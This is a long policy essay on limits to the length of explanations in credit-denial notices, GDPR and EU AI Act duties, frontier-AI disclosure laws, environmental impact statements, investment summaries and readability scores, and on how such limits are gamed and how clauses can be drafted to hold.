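Some of that 65% may come from related inputs. For example, 40 of the inputs might all depend on how long somebody has lived in the country, such as the age of the oldest local account, the number of local lenders and the time at the current address. Each lowers this applicant's score by only one point, so none comes near the top four. Together they lower it by 40 points, nearly three times as much as the missed payments do. If those 40 inputs had earned average points, the applicant would have scored 655 and got the loan. Changing only the payment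 record to average would have raised the score to 629, and the bank would still have refused.

If the bank treated the 40 inputs as a single factor called "length of record in this country", that factor would top the list. The four reasons would then account for 40 + 14 + 11 + 9 = 74 points, or 62% of the loss, in a letter of about the same length. A limit on the number of reasons therefore does little unless someone also defines what counts as one reason. A lender with credit files as detailed as those Blattner and colleagues used could group its inputs into reasons in many ways.

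The reasons for a score are harder to identify with a neural network because it doesn't give each input its own points. Lenders can use Shapley values, which they calculate by switching the inputs from a baseline to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the score that each input causes. Suppose a network deducts 30 points only from people who have both a short local record and a foreign employer. The whole deduction occurs when the second of these facts is switched in, so each is assigned 15 points on average. The lender's letter might list both as 15-point problems, although changing either one would restore all 30 points.

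Applicants don't see these figures. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against somebody. Under the commentary, for example, a letter may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". Lenders must also disclose a real reason even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan, as with the age of a car. The rules favor an accurate list over one that the applicant understands. They limit the number of reasons but require very little explanation of each.

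### The American rules in late 2026

Both rules about the number four still stand, but the CFPB's guidance on AI has changed. The agency had issued two circulars on lending by complex models. In the first, from 2022, it warned that a lender can't excuse a breach of the rules because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. In the second, CFPB (2023) told lenders that they couldn't just tick items on the checklist of common reasons in its sample letters if those items didn't accurately and specifically describe why an AI model had refused somebody.

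The CFPB then withdrew 67 of the guidance documents it had issued since 2011, effective 12 May 2025 (CFPB, 2025). They include the 2022 circular, listed on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page, and the 2023 circular, listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the agency didn't dispute the content of any of the documents. The CFPB withdrew them because its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance, not because it had changed its mind about AI.

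Lenders probably gained less from this than the headlines suggested. The circulars interpreted duties set out elsewhere, and the commentary on Regulation B still requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A bank that can't work out why its network rejected an applicant can't meet that requirement. Lenders also lost a plain official answer on whether complex models get an exception.

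The agency may have since repeated that answer. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that a Circular 2026-03, dated 5 May 2026, makes lenders that use complex algorithms fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons. That would quickly reverse the policy against guidance, and the number and subject closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the trade magazine may have confused the two. A lender should obtain the circular itself before relying on it.

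Regulation B also changed, but its rules on giving reasons did not. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The most important one ends the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because it harmed a protected group, even if the lender hadn't intended the harm. The other two concern special credit programs for disadvantaged groups and discouraging people from applying for credit. Without the effects test, people who suspect discrimination under this law will depend more on evidence of what the lender took into account, which makes the 65% missing from the letter a bigger problem.

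### "Concise" without a number

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no equivalent of the four factors. Article 12 requires companies to give people information about their data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", in clear and plain language. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. A company has to satisfy both articles, so its explanation must be both concise and meaningful.

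The EU's highest court had to decide what this means in a dispute over a phone contract of €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had turned down a customer after the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria automatically rated her creditworthiness. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. When she tried to enforce the decision, a second court was unsure what the company had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice.

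The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing an algorithm isn't enough, because an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. In the judgment itself, the court also ruled out a detailed description of every step in the process, so a bank can't comply by sending a customer 300 pages on what its network does with each input.

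The court suggested that an explanation might work if the company told people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual gives applicants the direction and size of the change they would need, which the American rules don't require. Instead of citing "card balances", for example, a lender could say "we would have approved you if your balances had been €2,000 lower".

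But the court didn't settle which counterfactual to give. The applicant who scored 615 would have got the loan with a local record of average length, or, with exactly 640 points, if missed payments and card balances had both been average. Both explanations are true and equally short. Only the first shows how the bank treats newcomers, so a bank with something to hide would choose the second. Someone who has just moved to the country may still find the second more useful, since they can pay down a card but would need years to build a longer record.

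The ruling is more helpful to overseers on trade secrets. National law can't exclude the customer's access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A company that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The overseer may therefore see more than the customer, and a requirement to keep the customer's letter concise doesn't limit what the company must submit. But this procedure applies only when there is a dispute, so most explanations will never reach an authority.

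### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. One, in Article 13, requires the company that builds a system, such as a software firm, to give the company that uses it, such as a bank, instructions with information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear". The Act has no rule for choosing between concision and completeness when complete information would take 500 pages.

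It does, however, require the instructions to cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups of people. The last item is the most useful to an overseer concerned about the newcomers. A software firm could still satisfy it with figures for men and women and never mention newcomers, but it couldn't use the requirement to be concise to justify reporting only average accuracy.

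Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". These resemble the "principal reasons" in American law, but come without guidance on how many to give. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so in many credit cases the GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling will matter more. Article 86 is most useful where a person makes the final decision after consulting the system, because the GDPR's rules mainly cover fully automated decisions.

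Under the Act's original timetable, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments known as the digital omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, move the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps the earlier date, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part. Lenders will probably dispute whether applicants can invoke Article 86 before December 2027.

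### Rules for frontier developers

Laws for the most capable models require far longer documents, and none of the main ones sets a binding maximum. The closest thing to a size limit is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide from 2025 to complying with the AI Act. Developers who sign it fill in a documentation form that recommends lengths for some answers, such as about 20 words for the model's architecture and about 400 for the main stages of training, but longer answers are allowed. These recommendations probably help developers judge how much detail the authorities want. Separate lengths for each question are better than one limit for the whole form, because a long answer about architecture doesn't reduce the space left for training.

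Under the code's safety provisions, developers of the riskiest models send the EU's AI Office full reports on their safety work. They also publish summaries if needed to deal with the risks, and may leave out sensitive details. The code doesn't specify a length for either document.

The EU sets a minimum for disclosures about training data. Developers must publish a summary of what they trained a model on, and the European Commission's template asks them to name the top 10% of the internet domains they collected text from, ranked by the amount of text. Smaller companies may list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is less. A developer that used two million domains would have to list 200,000 under the 10% rule. That list is too long to read through, but it can still be usable if each reader needs only one line of it, such as a newspaper searching for its own name.

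California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish their safety plans. Neither law sets a minimum or maximum length for these documents.

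California lets developers black out parts of a published document to protect things like trade secrets or public safety, but they have to describe and justify the deletions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A complexity budget could include the same condition. A bank that cut its discussion of newcomers to stay within two pages would then have to disclose that it had cut material on that subject.

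The reported terms of the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 don't specify how large the explanations given to auditors should be. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

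### A number or an open standard

A numerical limit gives lenders certainty about how many reasons to list, but not about which ones, which matters more. An American bank's lawyers can be sure that a letter with four key factors isn't too long, and software can print thousands of such letters a day. Dun & Bradstreet had no such limit to follow, and even after it lost in court, nobody could tell it what a sufficient explanation would look like. But which four reasons the American bank gives still depends on the comparison group and on how the bank groups its inputs, and neither the statute nor the commentary settles this.

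Enforcement has the same weakness. An examiner can see that a letter lists six key factors when the limit is five without access to the model. Finding out whether the bank omitted a principal reason, the more harmful breach, requires running the model. A regulator with few staff may be tempted to check the count because it is easier. Open standards are slow and expensive to enforce, and a customer has to care enough about a phone contract of €10 a month to go to court. But under an open standard such as the GDPR's, a court can reject an explanation that is short and accurate but useless, even if it contains only four items.

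A fixed number of reasons also suits some cases badly. If a lender automatically refuses people after a bankruptcy, one reason is enough, and the commentary requires the lender to give that specific reason. The applicant who lost 120 points across 184 inputs may need more than four reasons, or four broader ones. An open standard can cover both cases, as well as models that nobody had thought of when the rule was written. Covering unforeseen models matters more for AI than it did for the scorecards of 1985.

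American credit law already combines an open standard with an optional numerical shortcut in its rules on notices about worse loan terms. A lender must notify customers whose terms are "materially less favorable" than those that a substantial share of its customers get. It can compare customers case by case, or it can find the credit score that 40% of its customers reach and notify everyone below it. In an example from the examiners' guide, a lender with 10,000 customers finds that 4,000 of them score 700 or higher, so it notifies the other 6,000. A lender that gives its best terms to 80% of customers may use a lower cutoff that fits its own business.

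A regulator could write a budget for reasons in the same way. The open standard would require a concise explanation that includes every principal reason. A bank would automatically meet this standard if it gave no more than eight reasons and they accounted for at least half of the points the applicant had lost. For the applicant in the example, half is 60 points. If the bank lists its inputs one by one, it needs 13 reasons to reach 60, because after the first six no input took off more than a point. If it groups the 40 inputs that depend on time in the country into one reason, it needs only three reasons, and the letter has to begin with the one that the bank would otherwise have left out. The regulator would still have to approve the groups, since a bank that put all 300 inputs under "financial history" could explain every refusal with a single reason.

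## Page limits and readability scores in other fields

Credit law limits the number of reasons in a short letter. Other regulators have tried to limit much longer documents, usually with page limits. One of the best-recorded attempts is in American environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it carries out or approves a project with significant environmental effects, such as a pipeline. The public and the courts know far less about the project than the agency does, and they have to judge its decision largely from this statement.

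For decades, under a 1978 norm in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Environmental Impact Statement*, agencies were "normally" to keep the text of a final statement to less than 150 pages, or less than 300 for proposals of unusual scope or complexity.

### Six hundred pages instead of 150

Agencies rarely kept to the norm. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversaw these reviews, surveyed 656 final statements in *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020). They averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. Only 7% had 150 pages or fewer, and 27% had 300 or fewer. A few very long statements raised the average. Four of them, about a communications network for emergency services, averaged 5,654 pages each and made up about 5% of all the pages.

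These figures exaggerate how badly agencies broke the norm, because the council counted pages that the norm didn't cover. The norm applied only to the sections of a statement on the project's purpose, the alternatives, the affected environment and the environmental consequences. The 661 pages also include the cover, summary, table of contents and lists of the people who wrote or received the document. They include public comments and the agency's replies too, unless the agency put those in an appendix.

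The council separated the text from this supporting material only for 2018, when the text averaged 489 pages and the supporting material 178. Counting only the text, 19% of the statements had at most 150 pages and 51% had at most 300, the figure intended for unusual projects.

The survey also understates the length of some statements. When an agency issued a list of corrections instead of rewriting its draft, the council counted only the corrections. It found 20 such documents from 2010 to 2017, averaging 152 pages, so some of the statements that met the norm may have been lists of corrections to much longer drafts.

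Neither count includes appendices, which averaged 1,042 pages in final statements, with a median of 423. With appendices, the average statement was therefore about 1,700 pages long. Going by the 2018 figures, the norm applied to fewer than 500 of those pages.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, blames the courts for the length of environmental impact statements. Judges often agreed with a project's opponents that the agency could have studied something in more detail, so agencies wrote longer statements to protect themselves from lawsuits. The Council on Environmental Quality also lists the threat of lawsuits as a cause, along with technical complexity and the need to satisfy several agencies at once, but it didn't measure how much each contributed. The legal explanation is plausible because an agency risked little by writing 600 pages, while leaving out a topic could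 delay the project for years.

### The 2023 limits and the appendix

In 2020, the council made the norm a rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a statement could exceed 300 pages only if a senior official gave written approval and set a new limit. The council later replaced these regulations, but Congress put the same page limits into the statute in 2023, as the Department of the Interior's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) recounts. A statement may now have at most 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex. An environmental assessment, the shorter review for projects unlikely to have significant effects, may have at most 75.

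Citations and appendices don't count towards these limits, so commentators predicted that agencies would move extra material into the appendices. The environmental law scholar Dan Farber called the page limit "meaningless" for this reason, in a passage reproduced in The Smokey Wire's *Dan Farber Weighs in on NEPA Permitting Reform* (2023). The consulting firm ICF predicted in *New amendments to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* that the main document would become an extended executive summary and that the total length might barely fall.

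The Department of the Interior's *NEPA Streamlining Tip 2*, a sample page budget, also allows long appendices. It assigns them 150 to 300 pages, compared with 38 to 80 for the affected environment and 88 to 174 for the environmental consequences. An agency could follow this budget and produce an appendix as long as the statement itself.

Some agencies have since tried to stop this. The council withdrew its government-wide regulations in 2025, leaving agencies to write their own procedures. *Agency NEPA Guidance Comparison* (2025), a table by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, shows that all four agencies it covers kept the statutory page limits. One of them, the Department of Energy (2025), also restricted what an appendix may contain. An appendix may hold bulky material that supports the analysis, such as data, statistical calculations and brief descriptions of methods, but the analysis of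 environmental effects must be in the main text. The department also forbids staff to get around the limits by referring readers to other documents.

NASA adopted almost the same clause in July 2026. Under NASA's *Page limits*, appendices may not "provide additional substantive analysis", because this would circumvent the limits set by Congress. According to NASA Watch's *NEPA at NASA*, the agency put the rule into effect immediately and invited comments afterwards. The rule will affect few projects, since NASA completed only two of the 656 statements in the council's survey.

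The clause depends on the distinction between data and analysis, which is often unclear. Suppose a statement compares three routes for a road. A table of bird counts at each site is data, and a paragraph on which route would harm birds least is analysis. But a table of predicted bird deaths for each route could be either. If it goes in the appendix, the main text can refer to it, and most of the reasoning falls outside the page limit.

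NASA also specifies the paper size, one-inch margins and single-spaced 12-point type, so writers can't gain space by shrinking the print. Its rules on graphics are less clear. The paragraphs that set the limits exclude maps, diagrams and tables, but a later paragraph counts pages that contain such material. An agency with 40 pages of maps and a 150-page limit can't tell whether the maps count toward it.

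NASA's rule requires the statement to include a certificate that the agency made a good-faith effort to put the most important considerations within the page limit, and that anything it covered briefly or left out was "comparatively unimportant or frivolous". *Another Big Week for NEPA*, the law firm Bracewell's summary of other agencies' 2025 procedures, reports that they also require a certificate of good faith. The certificate makes the agency take responsibility for its choices, but NASA's rule doesn't require a list of what was left out. A bank under the same rule could omit its treatment of newcomers and certify that nothing important was missing.

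A 2025 Supreme Court decision may do more to shorten the statements than any of these clauses. The Court told judges to defer more to agencies on what a statement needs to cover. In a passage that the Department of Energy quotes in its procedures, the Court wrote, "Brevity should not be mistaken for lack of detail." Agencies will have less reason to include everything if judges stop ruling against them for omissions.

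### Page counts since 2023

Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, measured the length of the statements on energy projects before and after Congress set the limits. They worked with the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, and used a large public collection of NEPA documents. They calculated page counts by dividing the number of words in the main text by 500, following a definition the council used until 2025, rather than counting printed pages.

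| Final statements | What counts | Mean | Median | At most 150 pages | At most 300 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, 2013–2018 | Printed pages, without appendices | 661 | 447 | 7% | 27% |
| All agencies, 2018 only | Printed pages of main text | 489 | – | 19% | 51% |
| Energy projects, before the 2023 limits | Main text, 500 words a page | 317 | 260 | – | – |
| Energy projects, after the 2023 limits | Main text, 500 words a page | 269 | 212 | 32% | 65% |

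Only the last two rows of the table are comparable, and between them the mean length fell by 15% and the median by 18%. The difference between 661 pages and 269 doesn't measure the law's effect, because the rows cover different projects and define a page differently. More than a third of the later statements still exceeded 300 pages, the most that the law allows for any project.

Even this modest fall may have other causes. Zapatka and Landau point out that the comparison is only a correlation and they need more statements from projects that began after the law passed. Agencies were also changing in other ways. According to the Department of the Interior, the median time to complete a statement dropped from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, and that decline can't all be due to a law passed in mid-2023.

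Environmental assessments stayed about the same length. Zapatka and Landau suggest this is because most were already within the 75-page limit. Of the later ones, 83% met it. A limit that most documents already meet does little to shorten them, though it may stop them from growing.

The study didn't measure the appendices or the quality of the statements, so it can't show whether agencies removed padding, dropped useful analysis or moved text into the appendices, as Farber and ICF predicted. Congress also left the page limits weakly enforced. The 2023 law lets a project's sponsor go to court if an agency misses a deadline, but it provides no similar remedy for extra pages.

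Even full compliance with a page limit may not help readers much. E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed its own 150-page limit on the grounds that shorter documents could help officials and the public review them sooner. At 500 words a page, 150 pages is 75,000 words, which would take a person reading 238 words a minute more than five hours, not counting maps and appendices.

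### Three pages for an investment

Since 2018, EU law has required a key information document for many funds and other investment products sold to the public. The document may fill at most "three sides of A4-sized paper when printed", which is short enough for an ordinary customer to read in full. The rules also prescribe its headings, their order and the methods for calculating risk, costs and possible returns.

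Firms and investors soon complained that these documents were misleading, mainly because of how they presented future returns. Each document had to show several scenarios, including an "unfavourable" one, which firms calculated from the previous five years of prices. Markets had risen strongly in those years, so even the unfavourable scenario could look attractive. Suppose a fund had gained about 10% a year, with typical swings of 10 percentage points around that. A scenario at the tenth percentile, with only one outcome in ten being worse, would still show a gain of more than a fifth over the next five years.

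This mistake came from the prescribed formula, not the page limit, but a firm that disagreed with the formula couldn't replace the result with a better one. In January 2018, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates investment firms, acknowledged that some scenarios might be too optimistic and suggested that firms provide further explanation. After the UK left the EU, the FCA replaced the scenarios with a description in words. It also set a minimum risk score for venture capital trusts, which invest in small, young companies and had been getting scores that made them look too safe.

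The FCA then decided to abandon the document altogether. *Supporting informed decision making* (FCA, December 2025) contains the final rules for a more flexible "product summary". Firms could switch from 6 April 2026 and must do so by 8 June 2027. The FCA's main reasons are that the old documents follow rigid templates, contain too much information, rely on legal and financial jargon and put customers off. It adds that consumers usually don't read them, which suggests that even three pages can be too long for somebody choosing a fund.

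The new rules prescribe how firms calculate and present costs, risk and return, and past performance, so that customers can compare products. Firms decide most of the rest, including the design, and may add anything they think will help customers understand the product. Some firms asked the FCA to set page limits or templates, but it declined because it didn't think more standardisation would help.

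Closed-ended funds, which are companies whose shares investors buy on the stock market, objected to how the old template presented their running costs. They argued that these costs reduce the value of what the company owns, and that investors don't pay them directly as they would a fee. Listing the costs as charges, they said, therefore made the funds look more expensive than they were. Their campaign produced 115 of the 211 responses to the FCA's first consultation. The FCA still requires the funds to disclose these costs, but the new format, unlike the old template, lets them explain this point.

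The FCA's published reasons contain little evidence on whether the new summary will work better. Most participants in its behavioural testing said the key information documents were not engaging, but this doesn't show how well they understood them. Further tests on costs "reinforced the value of a single headline figure", but the FCA gives no numbers for this in its summary. It expects firms to consider how to test their own summaries, so better evidence may come later.

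A single headline figure also leaves things out. The FCA chose the ongoing annual cost. Firms must also disclose one-off costs and certain trading costs, but they don't have to include them in the headline. Suppose a fund charges 0.8% a year and a 3% entry fee, and has trading costs of 0.3%. Someone investing £10,000 would see a headline cost of £80, although the total for the first year is about £410. The FCA had proposed including one-off costs, but dropped the idea because respondents objected to putting them in a figure for a typical 12 months. That objection is fair for an investor who stays for 20 years, but one who sells after a year needs the total that includes one-off costs.

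The risk score raises the same problem. The FCA originally planned to give a score of 9 to any product that investors would find very hard to sell. The final rules instead add at least one point to such a product's score. A customer who sees a 5 can't tell from the number alone whether the price swings a lot or the price is steady but the product is hard to sell.

The EU is revising its document instead of replacing it. Since 2023, firms there have used a new method for the scenarios that draws on a longer price history. In May 2023, the European Commission proposed further changes, including a short box called "Product at a glance" at the top of the document. These changes are part of a wider package, on which negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025. The UK and the EU both worry that customers miss the main points, but the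 UK is responding with a freer format and the EU with a more carefully designed one. Comparing how well customers understand the two would be useful once all British firms have switched.

### Four pages, half a page and two pages

Three American rules show how much the effect of a limit depends on its details. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires health plans to summarise their benefits in a uniform format that "does not exceed 4 pages in length", in type no smaller than 12 points. The federal departments that wrote the detailed rules interpreted this as four double-sided pages, so insurers may fill eight sides, twice what most readers of the statute would expect. The departments had a lot to fit in, including a list of what the plan doesn't cover and worked examples of what a patient would pay, such as for having a baby. The EU's wording, "three sides", doesn't allow this reading.

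The limit for prescription drugs is more precise. A drug's full label can run to dozens of pages, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires newer labels to begin with a section of "highlights" for doctors. Its regulations limit this section to what would fit on half a letter-sized page, in two columns of 8-point type with half-inch margins. The highlights must include a warning that they omit some of the information needed to use the drug safely, and they point to the relevant sections of the full label.

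The FDA limits the highlights of a drug label to half a page. This excludes the boxed warning, which covers the most serious risks and has its own limit of 20 lines. A company therefore can't claim that routine dosing instructions left no room for a deadly side effect. The FDA often waives the half-page limit when it approves a label, so drugs with many uses or interactions can have longer highlights.

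Since 2020, American investment advisers and brokers have had to give ordinary clients a summary of at most two pages. A firm that is both an adviser and a broker may use four pages if it describes the two services together. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates these firms, originally proposed a four-page limit for all firms. The summary can link to fuller documents, and it must suggest questions for the client to ask, such as how the firm's conflicts of interest might affect them.

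The firm must answer yes or no to whether it or its staff have a legal or disciplinary history. The answer takes only a line or two, and the firm can't drop it to save space. An equivalent item for the bank would be a yes-or-no answer on whether its network treats any group of applicants differently from what the summary implies. If the answer were yes, the overseer would at least know to ask for more.

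### Readability scores for insurance

A page limit does nothing to stop dense writing. New York and Florida therefore require insurance policies to achieve a minimum score on the Flesch reading ease test, as Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Economic Curves*, note. The minimum in both states is 45. The formula is

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

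Higher scores mean easier text. The sentence "We will not pay for damage caused by a flood" has 10 words and 11 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 10 − 84.6 × 1.1, or about 104. An insurer could express much the same idea as "The company shall not indemnify the policyholder for deterioration attributable to inundation." That sentence has 12 words and 33 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 12 − 84.6 × 2.75, or about −38. A policy written entirely in this style would fail by a wide margin.

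The second sentence scores badly, but the test doesn't measure whether a sentence is informative. "We may pay or not pay as we see fit" has ten words of one syllable each and scores about 112, higher than the clear sentence about floods does. Putting its words in random order wouldn't change the score. The formula also penalises a long word that everybody knows, such as "refrigerator", more than a short technical one, such as "lien".

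Bucher and colleagues also point out that the score ignores the length of the whole text, because it is based on the average length of words and sentences. This matters for a complexity budget because an insurer could add 50 pages of short, simple and irrelevant sentences and raise its score.

### Whether simpler disclosures help

Most people never open the documents these rules are meant to improve. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019) ran six online experiments on contract terms and privacy policies for the British government. It cites estimates that from under 1% to about 20% of users open these documents online, and earlier research in which better presentation improved understanding.

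Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested whether simpler privacy notices inform people or stop them from behaving unwisely. They tried the techniques that lawmakers and interest groups recommend as best practice, as well as warning boxes that point out the least expected ways a firm uses personal data. A post of the same title by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) quotes their conclusion that none of the techniques made people better informed or changed their behavior.

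Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that mandatory disclosure fails, so readers might have suspected that he and Chilton designed the experiment to prove him right. To guard against this, they circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. That makes the result harder to dismiss, although finding no effect for one kind of notice doesn't prove that simplification never works.

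Bucher and colleagues, two of whom work at the US Federal Trade Commission, did find a benefit. They recruited 300 people online and showed each of them 36 privacy policies for imaginary apps. The top of the screen listed five "red flags" to avoid, such as the use of a phone's location. A policy was good if it contained at most two of them. Participants started each round with a 50% chance of winning $8. Accepting a good policy raised that chance, accepting a bad one lowered it by the same amount, and rejecting a policy left it unchanged. The change was 0, 5 or 50 percentage points, depending on the round.

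The researchers varied the policies in two ways. Some contained only the five items that mattered, while others had ten irrelevant items as well. Some used short, separate lines, and others had long sentences in legal language. To compare the versions, the researchers calculated a comprehensibility score from people's choices. If A(t) is the share of correct choices when the stakes are t, the score is

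C = 4 × ∫ (A(t) − ½) dt, with t running from 0 to ½.

Guessing gives a score of 0% and perfect choices give 100%. If readers chose correctly 75% of the time at every level of stakes, the integral would be ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and the score would be 50%. This score measures what readers do with a text, unlike the Flesch formula.

Irrelevant items and wordy language both led to worse decisions, but irrelevant items did more damage. People spent longer on a version with short lines and ten extra items than on one with wordy text about only the five relevant items, yet their decisions were less accurate. The Flesch score didn't reflect this effect, because it fell when the language was wordy but not when the researchers added irrelevant items. Raising the stakes made people more accurate with every version but didn't remove the differences between versions.

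Irrelevant items led people to reject more good policies, and wordy language led them to accept more bad ones. If auditors behave like these participants, an overseer who fears approving a dangerous model should worry about dense wording at least as much as about the number of items. A page limit could increase that risk by encouraging developers to pack the same content into fewer, denser sentences.

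The two experiments differ in ways that may explain their results. Bucher and colleagues paid people to make good decisions, told them exactly what to look for and made them scroll to the end of each policy before answering. The median participant spent 50 minutes on the task. Someone who wants to use an app has little reason to read even a simple notice, so simplifying it may change nothing. Auditors read as part of their job, so their situation is closer to that of the paid participants.

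But an auditor rarely has a complete list of red flags. The researchers in the experiment knew which ten items were irrelevant because they had chosen the five that mattered. A bank that removed everything its overseer hadn't asked about might remove the items about newcomers.

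## How limits are gamed, and how to write one that holds

Developers can meet a limit without simplifying anything by leaving out awkward items, redefining the unit, hiding complexity in definitions or annexes, or choosing a flattering explanation. Most of these tricks leave a sign that an overseer can look for, and a well-drafted clause can rule them out.

### Redefining the unit

American appeals courts limit the length of briefs, the written arguments that each side submits. In 2015 the limit for a main brief was 14,000 words. In the Federal Circuit case *Pi-Net International, Inc. v. JPMorgan Chase & Co* (2015), Pi-Net got under the limit by deleting spaces, so that a 14-word citation looked like a single word. When the court objected, Pi-Net offered a version that replaced citations with abbreviations such as "TOA1" and explained them only in the table of authorities. The judges described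 some of the abbreviations as nearly incomprehensible and dismissed the appeal.

A poorly chosen unit can also loosen a limit by accident. In 1998 the courts replaced a 50-page limit with a 14,000-word one by assuming 280 words a page. The committee that later revised the rule, quoted in How Appealing's *Memo on length limit history*, could find no basis for that figure. At least one court had used 250 words a page, based on a study of real briefs, which would have given a limit of 12,500. The committee believed the switch had inadvertently lengthened briefs.

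The obvious loophole in a rule list is the word "or". "Refuse anyone who missed two payments, or has an overdraft, or moved house twice" looks like one rule but contains three. An overseer can prevent this by defining a rule as one outcome with at most three conditions, all joined by "and". An explanation that is short in one unit but long in another, such as five rules that fill two pages, is a warning sign. American health-plan summaries grew from four pages to eight sides because the limit left such details open.

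The overseer also has to say what doesn't count toward the limit. A notice from the First Circuit, another federal appeal court, exempts items such as the cover page, the table of contents and the table of citations, and requires a certificate that the document is within the limit. Writers could get around a limit by moving material into any exempt item. The codes in the JPMorgan case would have saved words only because the table that explained them didn't count.

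### Moving complexity into the definitions

An invented term in a rule list works much like those codes. In the extreme case, the list is a single rule that tests the network's own score. The sign of such a term is a very short explanation that has almost perfect fidelity but that nobody could apply to an application form by hand.

The remedy is to count what the terms contain. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, do this for sparse autoencoders, which describe activations with a few features from a long list. They measure an explanation by its description length, the number of bits needed to send it to somebody else. For each token, this is at most about

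L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits needed to state how active each one is, and D is the number of features on the list. The logarithm is the cost of saying which features are active. An autoencoder for GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000, and B = 7, needs about 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations would take 5,376.

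Now suppose that the list has a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature is ever active, so this explanation would meet any cap on active features. But it takes about 2,000 bits to say which one it is, more than the description with 65 features needs. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, which seems to come from multiplying by 7 where their formula adds 7. They also note that the autoencoder loses some information, so the comparison flatters it slightly.)

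The number of active features can fall while the description gets longer. Suppose two unrelated facts are each true of half of all applicants. If an explanation has one feature for each fact, one feature is active on average and the description takes 2 bits. If it has three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", the average drops to 0.75, but the description takes about 2.4 bits. A cap on active features rewards the second version, just as it rewards the feature absorption found in language models.

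Ayonrinde and colleagues compared equally accurate autoencoders for handwritten digits. Those with very few active features had learned something close to whole digits from the data, while the one with the shortest description had learned pen strokes that many digits share. More recently, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used description length to compare ways of describing concepts in an image model.

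These figures leave out the list of features. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the list adds a negligible amount to the total length over a large data set, because it has to be sent only once. An auditor who reads one summary of one loan model can't spread that length over many examples, so each definition should count in full toward the limit.

Bits are also an awkward unit for a bank, since nobody knows how many bits "debt-to-income ratio" amounts to for a loan officer. A more practical clause would count a term as one condition if it appears on the application form or on a list the overseer has approved. Any other term would count as the number of conditions in its definition. An index built from a dozen bank records would count as twelve conditions, and a score computed by a neural network would exceed any limit.

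### Moving content into another document

In *Promptu Systems Corporation v. Comcast Cable Communications, LLC* (2024), a brief referred the Federal Circuit's judges to almost 2,000 words of argument in another case. If those words had counted, the brief would have been more than 1,300 words over its limit. Comcast's lawyer said the reference would save the court's time. The judges replied that looking up arguments in several briefs isn't efficient, and that the practice is unfair to the other side. The court had already admonished the same law firm for it in an earlier case. The judges accepted that the lawyer hadn't known about that decision and imposed no penalty, but warned that future offenders would probably face one.

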